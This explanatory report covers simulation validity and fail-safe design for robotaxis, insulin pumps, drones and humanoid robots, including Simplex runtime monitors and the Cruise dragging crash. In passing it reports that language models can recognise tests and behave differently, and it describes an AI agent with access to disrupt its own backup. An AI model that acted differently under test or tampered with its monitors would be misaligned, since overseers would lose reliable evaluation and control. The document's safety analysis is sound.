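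These samples are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both settings, a split as lopsided as four to nothing would occur about 8% of the time. The end-to-end system's split of five to nothing would occur under 1% of the time. The hybrid with real sensor data also reproduced the modular system's collisions at the same obstacle, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It is less clear how far the results apply to a full-size car outdoors.

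### Physics and contact

The same researchers sent identical recorded commands to the real and simulated model cars. With the steering straight, the simulated car travelled 30% further, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average speed the paper gives for it. The turning results are clearer. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. The researchers suspect that someone calibrated the simulation on right turns and missed the difference between the real car's left and right steering.

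Feedback compensates for much of this error. When the software could track the car's position and correct its steering, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.07 to 0.13 metres on most courses, and by 0.38 metres on a sharp turn. This helps explain why physics mattered less than perception in the obstacle tests. Physics matters more in an emergency stop, when there may be no time or grip left for a correction.

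Contact is harder to simulate, because a slight difference in position or pressure can decide whether a foot grips or slips. This may partly explain why simulation predicted so little about the four-legged robot in the Sim2Val study, although that test didn't isolate the cause. Simulators for insulin pumps have to model the wearer's body, and their known weak point is low blood sugar.

### Computer timing

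A simulator may run the product's software on a different computer from the one used in the field, where commands may take longer to arrive. In the braking example, the simulated car stops with 2.2 metres to spare. At 50 km/h, a braking command that arrives 0.16 seconds late uses up that margin.

The model-car experiment could not measure the effect of moving the driving software from a workstation to the computer in a product. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the software on the same workstation in every version of the test, including the real-world one, to keep delays comparable, which was sensible for a study of sensors and motion.

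Timing gets little attention in the wider literature as well. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 179 studies that try to reduce the reality gap, and it lists two that do so by modelling computing time. One fitted its model to measurements of a real processor that was not running in a car, and the other added artificial delays. A direct comparison would run the same scenario on the workstation and on the car's computer, under a realistic load, and record when each command reaches the brakes.

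### Behaviour that changes in a test

Pedestrians respond to a robotaxi, so a simulator also needs a model of them. One way to build it is to observe people in virtual reality, where they can't be hit by a car. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, tested whether people behave the same way in virtual reality as in real life. They compared the behaviour of 18 adults, aged 24 to 62, at a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and in a life-size virtual copy of it.

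Participants encountered a self-driving car in virtual reality and in the real world. In both settings, the car approached at 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking either gently over about 39 metres or harder over about 19. In half of the crossings, a light on the car changed from red to green to show that it had detected them. Participants were more cautious and curious in virtual reality, which affected their speed and decisions. If simulated pedestrians were modelled on this behaviour, a robotaxi would face an easier test in the simulator than on the street.

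Half of the participants had never worn a virtual reality headset, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their caution. The car also gave way in every crossing, so the study did not test how people react to one that doesn't. Only this study, of the survey's 235, reported a measure comparing how human participants behave in the two settings. Even a model that is accurate at launch may become outdated, because people may step out more boldly once they learn that robotaxis usually stop.

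The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that language models can identify a situation as a possible test. A model that does so may behave differently in real use. The institute tested a language model, not an embedded product, so its result doesn't show that a robot that uses such a model as its planner would do the same.

### Judging a simulator's credibility

Assessors can judge whether a simulator is good enough only for a particular purpose. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiation of international vehicle rules, has published guidelines on this. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator under conditions those comparisons did not cover.

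Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also requires physical checks of the models in its virtual tests, but its protocol permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car doesn't have to detect its surroundings with realistic sensors. That is reasonable for testing how a car brakes and steers. However, in the model-car experiment, every failure disappeared when the car had perfect knowledge of the obstacles, so a good result under idealised perception is little evidence that a car will recognise an obstacle.

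A sound assessment starts with a specific claim, such as that the car stops for pedestrians on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. The assessor sets the largest acceptable difference between simulation and reality, then measures the actual difference using physical tests that the developers didn't use to tune the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report every combination of passes and failures in simulated and physical tests, and to separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark, where a small error can change the result. A second simulator may help to find failures, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that either matches reality, because they may share the same mistakes.

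An imperfect simulator can still be useful if engineers have measured its error. Suppose paired tests in the relevant conditions show that real stopping distances exceed simulated ones by at most six metres. A simulated stop with ten metres to spare is then still good evidence that the real car will stop in time, but one with 2.2 metres to spare doesn't show whether it will.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest, can turn such measurements into a limit that holds with a known probability. For example, engineers could run 99 paired tests and rank them, from smallest to largest, by how far the real stopping distance exceeded the simulated one. The next test has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the 95th value. This holds only if the next test comes from the same mix of conditions as the other 99, so a limit from dry roads can't be relied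 on for ice. The 95% is also an average over all tests, so the limit could hold nearly always on straight roads and fail much more often on bends.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the decision. Engineers searching for bugs can tolerate many false alarms, because someone will check each one. When they compare two software versions, the simulator mainly has to rank them correctly, and a constant error may cancel out, as it does in Sim2Val. Estimating a crash rate requires far more accuracy. Developers also have to consider which comparisons to repeat whenever they change the simulator, the sensors or the driving software.

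### What a formal bound assumes

The value of a mathematical bound on the gap depends on which two things it compares. The stochastic simulation-gap function that Sangeerth and colleagues introduced in 2026 bounds the difference between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator with random disturbances. It covers real-world behavior only by assuming that the simulator closely resembles reality.

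Let x be the robot's current state, such as its position and heading, u the command it receives, and w the random disturbance. The simple model predicts the next state f(x, u), and the simulator produces f̂(x, u, w). For each component i of the state, the gap function γ satisfies:

|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

E is the average over the random disturbances. In words, the simulator's average result differs from the simple model's prediction by at most γ, which can vary with the state and the command.

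To estimate γ for a small wheeled robot, the researchers sampled states from the whole area where it could move. For each state and command, they ran the simulator 1,000 times and averaged the results. Using a form of function chosen in advance, they then fitted the smallest one that covered all the observed differences, with allowances for error in the averages and for states between samples. They designed a controller that could cope with errors up to γ. It had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 44 for a controller designed without accounting for the random disturbances. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate in the simulator could still be as high as 0.3%.

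The method requires a limit on how widely the simulator's results vary. It also requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the starting state causes only a limited change in the next state. Contact can break this condition, since a wheel that clips a kerb may start in almost the same place as one that just misses it. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate smoothness from data, but samples can miss a sudden change between them.

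The guarantee also covers only the average path. If half of the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. All 1,000 runs were safe in this experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Sangeerth and colleagues report a 95.95% probability that their guarantee holds for the wheeled robot, but this may be too high. Their formula for the chance that an average is off by more than the allowance divides the variance limit by the number of runs times the square of the allowance. Their published values for position give 0.007 / (1,000 × 0.01²), or 7%, but they list 0.28%. They tested the method only in simulators and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

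### Whether the simulation includes the fallback and the human

A product may pass every driving test and still have an untested fallback or depend on a remote helper whom nobody simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a simulated driving test into the road and weather, other road users, sensing, positioning, vehicle motion and the onboard computer, but don't include a remote helper. The model-car experiment counted collisions and lane departures but had no separate category for a car that stopped safely and asked for help. Companies may test fallbacks and remote help more thoroughly in private, but a published pass rate for driving is not evidence that they work.

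The easiest way to simulate a human helper is with a script that answers at once and is always right. This tests little beyond whether the car sends a request and can use the reply. A more realistic script would take as long as real workers do, and would sometimes answer wrongly or not at all. If one answer in 50 is wrong and the car catches nine out of ten wrong answers, one request in 500 will still lead to a wrong manoeuvre, whereas a simulation with the perfect script would put that rate at zero.

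Simulated traffic also has to keep moving while the car waits for an answer. Suppose a robotaxi requests approval to cross the centre line and pass a delivery van. The worker sees a clear road and approves, but the approval arrives 20 seconds after the request, when a bus is approaching. The test should show whether the car checks the road again before it pulls out. It can't show this if the simulation pauses during the wait, because the road will still be clear when the approval arrives.

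A test of a fallback should cover what happens after the fallback begins. If the run ends as soon as a robotaxi starts to slow down, engineers won't learn whether it stops on a railway crossing, whether the driver behind can avoid it, or how the passenger gets out. The run should continue until the passenger is safe and the car has either resumed its trip or been removed from the road. A test of an insulin pump that loses its sensor signal at midnight should run until morning, in case the wearer sleeps through the alarm.

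## How fail-safe modes are designed

When part of a product fails, the product can stop, work less well, or keep working normally. Engineers call these responses fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational, but they don't use the terms consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that many publications on automated driving use the terms without defining them. It defines them by whether the product remains safe, meaning that it poses no unreasonable risk, and whether it still does its job.

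| Response to a fault | Still safe? | Still does its job? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, as well as before | An airliner's spare flight computer takes over from a faulty one |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, but less well | A car with an engine fault drives on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | A lift that loses power stops and holds its position |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Makes no difference | A car's only steering motor fails at high speed |

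A lift can stop after a fault, because standing still is normally safe. In a typical design, electric power holds the brake open against a spring. If the power fails, the spring closes the brake without a computer. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to keep working after a fault. A car can stop, but it needs brakes and steering until it has stopped.

Even the lift is fail-safe only in some situations, since stopping between floors is a poor response to a fire. Stolte and colleagues apply each label to a particular combination of faults, not to a whole product. Carmakers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time. This keeps the analysis manageable, because a product with 100 possible faults has 4,950 possible pairs. The assumption is wrong when a common cause, such as water in an electronics compartment, produces several faults at once.

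A part can also have a different label from the whole system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering driven by two motors. If one motor develops a fault, it stops applying force so that it can't work against the other. That motor is fail-safe because it has stopped doing its job without causing danger. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor is strong enough to do all the work, and fail-degraded if the second motor can still steer the car safely but with less force. The phrase "fail-safe mode" is looser and usually covers degraded operation as well as a full stop.

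### The minimal risk condition

A robotaxi's main fail-safe mode ends in the minimal risk condition, and engineers call the driving that leads to it the minimal risk manoeuvre. The condition comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation. J3016 describes only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, so the remaining risk isn't necessarily the lowest possible, despite the name. Negotiators of United Nations vehicle rules have begun to use a more modest name. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* summarises a change that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

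The best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. According to *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may stop at once. Under the proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. The guidance doesn't specify where, and its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

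A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that J3016's account of the minimal risk condition is circular, because it lets the condition vary with the extent of the system's own failure. If the condition is whatever stop a system can manage, a car that can only ever stop in its lane always reaches it, and so would count as Level 4, the level at which the car must handle its own fallback.

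The post therefore distinguishes the best stop a system can attain from the stop people should expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both the best attainable stop and the expected one. If a collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but the driving system has still failed because the expected stop is on the shoulder. According to the post, it can be hard to say which parts belong to the driving system; a brake actuator, for example, could be counted as part of it or not. The distinction is still useful, because without it a manufacturer could excuse a bad stop by saying the car lacked a backup that the manufacturer itself had chosen not to install.

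The same ambiguity affects safety statistics. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment on the UN's reporting rules, notes that companies must report a car that fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A company could therefore report few failures even if many of its cars' stops were unsafe.

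The manoeuvre also has to work with whatever equipment still functions. BSI's *Minimal Risk Maneuver (MRM) for automated driving* describes a project that starts with the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. Any more complex manoeuvre requires a path, and the path-planning software may have failed.

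Stolte and colleagues describe a design that prepares for a failure of the main driving software. Besides its normal plan, the software produces an emergency path and a maximum speed along it, and passes both to a separate emergency-stop system called Safe Halt. If the main software fails, Safe Halt already has a path to follow, but that path can go out of date. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, and the emergency system won't react to a pedestrian who steps out in that time unless it has working sensors.

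### The Simplex architecture

A fallback is useful only if something triggers it in time. Engineers can't prove that a large neural network will always drive safely, but they can often prove that a simple braking program will stop a robot under stated conditions. The Simplex architecture combines the two, an approach also called runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering and operations, credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and describes its spread to flight control and spacecraft.

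*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The AI controller proposes a command, such as driving forward at 2 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts the device's position and speed at the next check if it carries out the command.
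3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still bring the device to safety from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over.
5. Once the device has recovered, the monitor may give control back to the AI.

The backup can have a simpler job than the AI, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's AI has to find its way through a crowded building, while its backup may only have to brake. Simplex can also be used with an AI whose inner workings are unknown. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which relies on checks during use and would suit a manufacturer that buys its AI model from another company.

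One alternative to Simplex is a safety filter, which adjusts unsafe commands instead of handing over control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for devices with limited computing power because filters can chatter (make rapid, jerky corrections), blends of two controllers are hard to certify, and some other methods need too much computation.

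With Simplex, even an AI that gives terrible commands can't cause a collision that the monitor and backup can prevent. But the monitor needs data on where the obstacles are. In the model-car experiment, a monitor that shared the modular system's obstacle detector would have missed the same obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception and favours combining different algorithms or sensor types, which are less likely to share a fault.

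Running two copies of the same program gives little protection against a bug, because both copies contain it. *GURU* reports that these shared software faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use backups with different designs.

### Switching early enough

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its backup brakes at 2 m/s², and there is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. With v for speed, t for reaction time and a for braking, the stopping distance is:

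d = v·t + v²/(2a) = (2 × 0.3) + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

The monitor has to switch to the backup earlier than this because it only checks at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, it may find the wall 1.61 metres away, allow the AI to continue, and next check at 1.41 metres. The backup can no longer stop the robot in time, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The monitor therefore has to test whether the backup could still succeed at the next check, which adds 0.2 metres to the switching distance.

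Each row below changes one condition from the original example.

| Condition | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds | 1.8 m |
| The robot drives at 1 m/s | 0.55 m |
| A slippery floor halves the braking | 2.6 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 3.55 m |

The last distance is so long because the robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and the person covers another 1.95 metres in that time. A proof that switching at 1.8 metres always prevents a collision can mislead if it assumes a dry floor, because the robot could still hit the wall at 1.3 to 1.4 m/s on a wet one. The safest response is to plan for the worst floor the robot is meant to work on, though this makes it more cautious on every other floor.

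A single formula isn't enough to determine when a machine with more complicated motion, such as a robot arm carrying a swinging load, should switch to its fail-safe mode. Engineers can work out approximate switching conditions in advance, or the monitor can predict the machine's possible movements during use. Prediction is more flexible, but it has to finish before the next check.

### Insulin pumps, drones and humanoids

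People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, so an insulin pump can't stop for long. Its usual fallback is to deliver insulin at a preset rate. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) makes nonbinding recommendations for devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment, including insulin delivery systems. In one similar example, a device switches to a fallback mode and alerts the user when a sensor disconnects.

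Returning an insulin pump to its preset rate can't undo an earlier dose. Suppose a pump responds to a large meal by doubling its delivery from one to two units an hour for two hours, then loses its sensor signal and returns to the preset rate. It has delivered two extra units, and some of that insulin hasn't acted yet. If the meal contained less carbohydrate than expected, the wearer's blood sugar may still fall too far. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limiting the total amount of insulin delivered over time, including insulin that hasn't yet acted.

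Automation can also hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps a reading normal by giving more and more of a drug, no alarm sounds, and the patient may get worse quickly when the device falls back to a lower preset level. The FDA therefore recommends showing the user how much the device has delivered and warning them if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

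A drone that loses its radio link is usually undamaged and can keep flying. Many consumer drones wait briefly for the link to return, climb to a preset height, fly back to their take-off point by satellite navigation, and land. The Simplex rule applies here to the battery. A drone 3 kilometres from home that flies at 10 m/s needs five minutes to return, or ten against a 5 m/s headwind, so it has to turn back while it still has enough charge for the longer trip. Radio interference may also block satellite navigation, and the drone may then have to land wherever it is.

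Many machines, such as lifts, stop safely when someone cuts their power, but a humanoid robot uses its motors continuously to stay upright and can fall without them. As a rough guide, when a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples, its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit before turning off its motors, but it needs power and working balance control until it is down. If the balance control has failed, the main protection is to keep people out of reach.

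Safety standards for robots that balance actively are unfinished. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation on the text has begun. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the corresponding European project to January 2026. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in someone's home. A framework from a humanoid study group at IEEE, an engineering association, calls for stability measurements, test methods and standards for how a robot responds to a fall, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

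### Checking a language model's commands

A language model can propose actions that its designers never considered, so manufacturers can't list every bad plan in advance. Rüb and Gerhards propose an AI-free check that can still block any command that breaks a fixed limit, such as one that would overheat a boiler. They also suggest simple local reflexes that work without waiting for a remote model, such as stopping a motor when its vibration exceeds a set level.

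*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a more elaborate version for a hypothetical agent that manages a vehicle fleet's batteries. When a battery overheats, the language model may propose running the vehicle at reduced power. An execution gateway then checks the command's format and limits and tests it in a simulation. The agent may carry out only reversible actions with capped settings. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle, gives a short explanation and contacts a person. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a parked vehicle, but less so if the battery is about to catch fire.

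A record of rejected commands can help engineers find faults in the model or the rules. In *ADMITBench*, a language model proposes an industrial action, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and explains the first check it failed. This is a benchmark, not a live safeguard, but a product could log its rejections in the same way.

Checks on individual commands are good at enforcing physical limits, such as how far and how fast an arm may move, but much worse at accounting for context. A robot that carries a mug of hot tea over a baby may stay within every limit on speed, force and position. Commands that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in sequence, such as putting a towel on a cooker and later turning the cooker on. To catch such cases, the check needs information about the objects involved and the earlier steps, which makes it harder to verify.

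### An instrument that runs without its AI

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes Pupavision, a working camera that combines a language model with a simple fallback. The camera is built from about $45 to $75 of parts and photographs fruit flies as they develop in a University of Virginia incubator. An AI coding agent runs on its small computer, using a model in the cloud, to check the instrument every day and repair its software. The fallback is a separate program without AI that takes a picture every ten minutes and needs neither the agent nor the internet.

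The researchers adopted this design after an earlier version failed. In that version, the camera program took its pictures from a live video service. Somebody stopped the service while working on an unrelated display, nothing restarted the recording, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. At the normal rate, about 306 pictures were missed.

Sadler and colleagues then added an external heartbeat. The device sends regular messages to a separate service, which alerts a researcher by phone if the messages stop. This also works after a total power failure, when the device can't send an alarm. Many drones similarly detect a lost link when expected signals stop arriving.

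In a 26-day trial that began in June 2026, the new version stored about 3,580 of the 3,744 pictures expected from 26 full days. It kept recording during the 11 days when the agent was offline. This is good evidence that the camera can work without the agent, but weaker evidence that it is safe from the agent, which has enough access to interrupt the recording or change the analysis software. The researchers recommend narrower permissions and protected copies of the pictures before wider use. In a product that could injure someone, the AI should not be able to alter its own backup or monitor.

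The last safeguard is a person who can reach the instrument and unplug it. This works for a camera because unplugging it can only lose data, and the researchers still count the flies by hand. But unplugging a standing humanoid robot could cause the accident the person wanted to prevent.

### The cost of false triggers

A cautious monitor will sometimes start a fallback when nothing is wrong. Suppose a robot's monitor checks for danger ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million. The robot will stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 such robots will make about 36 unnecessary stops an hour.

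Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring three bad readings in a row, but with ten checks a second this delays the response by 0.2 seconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.4 metres in that time, so its monitor has to begin reacting at a greater distance, where more harmless objects will set it off. Requiring three readings also doesn't prevent false alarms caused by a lasting fault, such as dirt on a lens, because it affects all three.

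False triggers can cause harm. A robotaxi that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and a humanoid that shuts down for no reason may fall on someone. An insulin pump that switches out of automatic control too easily gives its wearer a less suitable dose and may wake them at night. People who get many false alarms tend to ignore them or turn them off, and then miss the real ones.

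A gentler first response often helps. The robot in the earlier example could slow to 1 m/s when it detects a person some distance away. Its own stopping distance would fall from 1.6 to 0.55 metres, and it would need to brake hard less often. Designers can also give the AI information from the safe controller so that it can avoid commands that would trigger the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* attributes this approach to an earlier design called Neural Simplex.

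The rule for returning control to the AI also needs a margin. If the monitor switches to the backup when clear space falls to 1.8 metres and switches back at 1.81, the robot may repeatedly start and stop. Designers can require, for example, three metres of clear space for two seconds before the AI takes over again.

### Who may restart the device

Stolte and colleagues cite two automotive authorities who say a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as resetting it from outside. Simplex allows an automatic return to normal operation. Either rule can be right, depending on the setting. Automatic return works for a warehouse robot that stopped for a passing trolley, because the robot can resume once its sensors show a clear path. It also works for Pupavision's recording program, which restarts by itself after a crash because an extra photograph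 does no harm.

When a device lacks information it needs to restart safely, a person should decide whether it restarts. Suppose an insulin pump loses its sensor signal, and the wearer notices high blood sugar and injects four units of insulin with a pen. If the pump resumes automatic control without a record of the injection, it may give a second dose for the same high blood sugar. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for any treatment they gave in the meantime. Koopman makes a similar argument about the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for a remote worker's approval.

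The person using a device needs to know why it stopped. Someone wearing an insulin pump can replace a loose glucose sensor, but probably can't judge whether the pump's motor is faulty. On industrial machines, releasing the emergency stop button normally only permits a restart, and someone has to give a separate start command after checking that nobody is in the way. A household robot could use the same two steps and reserve the second for an adult. If a fault keeps coming back, the device should stay off until a technician has looked at it.

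## When stopping is not safe

Many fail-safe modes follow a simple rule: when in doubt, stop. A stationary machine can't run into anyone, and stopping usually needs less working equipment than finishing the job. But a stop keeps people safe only if four premises hold:

1. The device diagnoses its situation correctly.
2. The manoeuvre that takes it to the safe state is itself safe.
3. Once stopped, the device puts nobody at unreasonable risk.
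4. Someone can get it out of that state.

If each premise held in 99% of stops, independently of the others, at least one would still fail in about one stop in 25. The premises also tend to fail together, because a device that misjudges its situation will often choose the wrong manoeuvre. A robotaxi in San Francisco did this on 2 October 2023.

### The Cruise crash

A driverless robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the intersection against her signal. She passed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi. Koopman reconstructed what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times below are measured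 from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classes the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
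| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote workers connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a restricted mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

The car braked late, but braking was the right response. Its software could not identify the object ahead, so it treated it as a possible person and braked hard. When the car hit the person, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, so it did, even though it had run over someone.

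The collision detector relied on the object positions the software had tracked just before the impact. By then the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian steadily, and the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The same failure of perception contributed to both the late braking and the wrong diagnosis. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would probably have found nothing wrong.

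Pulling over is normally sensible because it takes the car out of traffic, but with a person underneath, any movement was dangerous. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early only because the wheel slip happened to trigger another fallback. The software treated the slip as a driving problem and did not recognise its cause.

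Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because San Francisco's residents and officials had heavily criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. The published parts of the investigation don't confirm this. If he is right, an attempt to fix one kind of unsafe stop helped cause a worse accident.

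The remote workers in Arizona connected at most 3.2 seconds after the car first stopped. One described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited a few seconds, someone who knew this could have told it to stay where it was, though it is less certain that they would have. Twenty minutes later, Cruise's incident team graded the crash as a minor collision, based on what the remote centre had told them.

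The crash is strong evidence against moving after a collision, but not against the first stop. If the car had stayed there, blocking the lane would have been justified.

### Blocking traffic and emergency crews

Other robotaxis have blocked lanes with less reason. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 public reports of trouble with automated vehicles, most of them robotaxis. In Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. In 2024, several robotaxis there pulled over during severe weather, as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and streetcars. The problem isn't limited to cars, since a food delivery robot got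 in the way of a fire engine in 2025.

These vehicles could do harm without hitting anyone. A stop that may well have reduced the risk to a robotaxi's passenger can still harm a patient who is waiting for an ambulance. Software that defines safety as avoiding collisions will not account for this harm. It may select a gap beside an ambulance as a good place to stop, though the crew may need that space for a stretcher.

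However, the incident table can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't give the total number of miles, trips or stops. Tandon and colleagues drew on news reports, public hearings and official records, where dramatic cases are more likely to appear, and five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing. The table also doesn't compare robotaxis with human drivers, who double-park and block ambulances too. It records the obstruction but not whether it harmed any patients.

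Four of the entries involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. One robotaxi pulled forward during a police stop, another drove away from officers, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines. The fourth entry is the Cruise crash. These cases show that robotaxis handle emergencies badly, but they support stopping more readily or staying stopped.

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), also reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, both by blocking ambulances and by driving into active scenes. Its July letter to developers gave no counts, but it rejected the possible defence that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Cities have them every day, so developers can hardly call them unforeseeable.

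Tandon and colleagues propose that cars learn to recognise police officers and other people with authority over traffic, and to follow their gestures and spoken instructions. This would help a car that has stopped in the wrong place but can still drive, though not one whose brakes have locked. The developer would also have to prevent pranksters from giving the same orders.

### Losing a remote driver

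Stopping poses a different danger when a remote driver loses the connection to the vehicle. The vehicle may be unable to drive itself, so a common design is to brake at once. The driver behind sees no obstacle, red light or other reason to expect sudden braking.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven vehicle losing its connection and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city road, then varied how hard the front vehicle braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted.

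| Reaction time of the driver behind | Scenes with a collision, braking at 3.41 m/s² | Scenes with a collision, braking half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The lower figure in each range comes from a model in which the following driver brakes at a constant rate after the delay. The higher figure comes from a model, used mainly to study traffic flow, in which the driver adjusts speed to the gap ahead.

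A short calculation shows why reaction time matters so much. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v and brake at the same rate b, but the driver behind reacts τ seconds late. Each vehicle covers v²/(2b) while braking, and the one behind first covers an extra v·τ. To avoid a collision, the gap must therefore be larger than:

v·τ = 13.9 × 2 = 27.8 metres

This assumes a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a reaction time of two seconds. Many drivers follow more closely than that. If the front vehicle brakes half as hard and the one behind still brakes at the full rate b, the gap needed falls to bτ²/2, or about 6.8 metres. But the front vehicle then takes 57 metres to stop instead of 28, and nobody is steering it over that distance.

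Reaction times of two seconds or more are cautious assumptions, since many drivers would react faster. Some newer cars would also brake automatically. The percentages are shares of the recorded scenes and don't measure how often connections fail. Many scenes are consecutive frames of the same two vehicles, so the 186,000 scenes represent a smaller number of separate encounters. Brettin and colleagues present the simulation only as evidence that such collisions are plausible, and it supports that claim well.

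The result applies most directly to remote driving. A robotaxi that receives only remote assistance may not need to brake when the connection drops, as long as its software can handle the road it is on.

### Getting out of a safe state

A robotaxi that has reached a minimal risk condition may still be faulty, carrying a passenger and surrounded by traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found that most research on the manoeuvres used to reach this condition doesn't cover what happens after the car stops. They studied what should happen next, mainly for privately owned cars, and listed almost 30 reasons why a car might have stopped. These include a failed power supply, a lost radio link, local fog, a passenger's interference and events the designers never considered.

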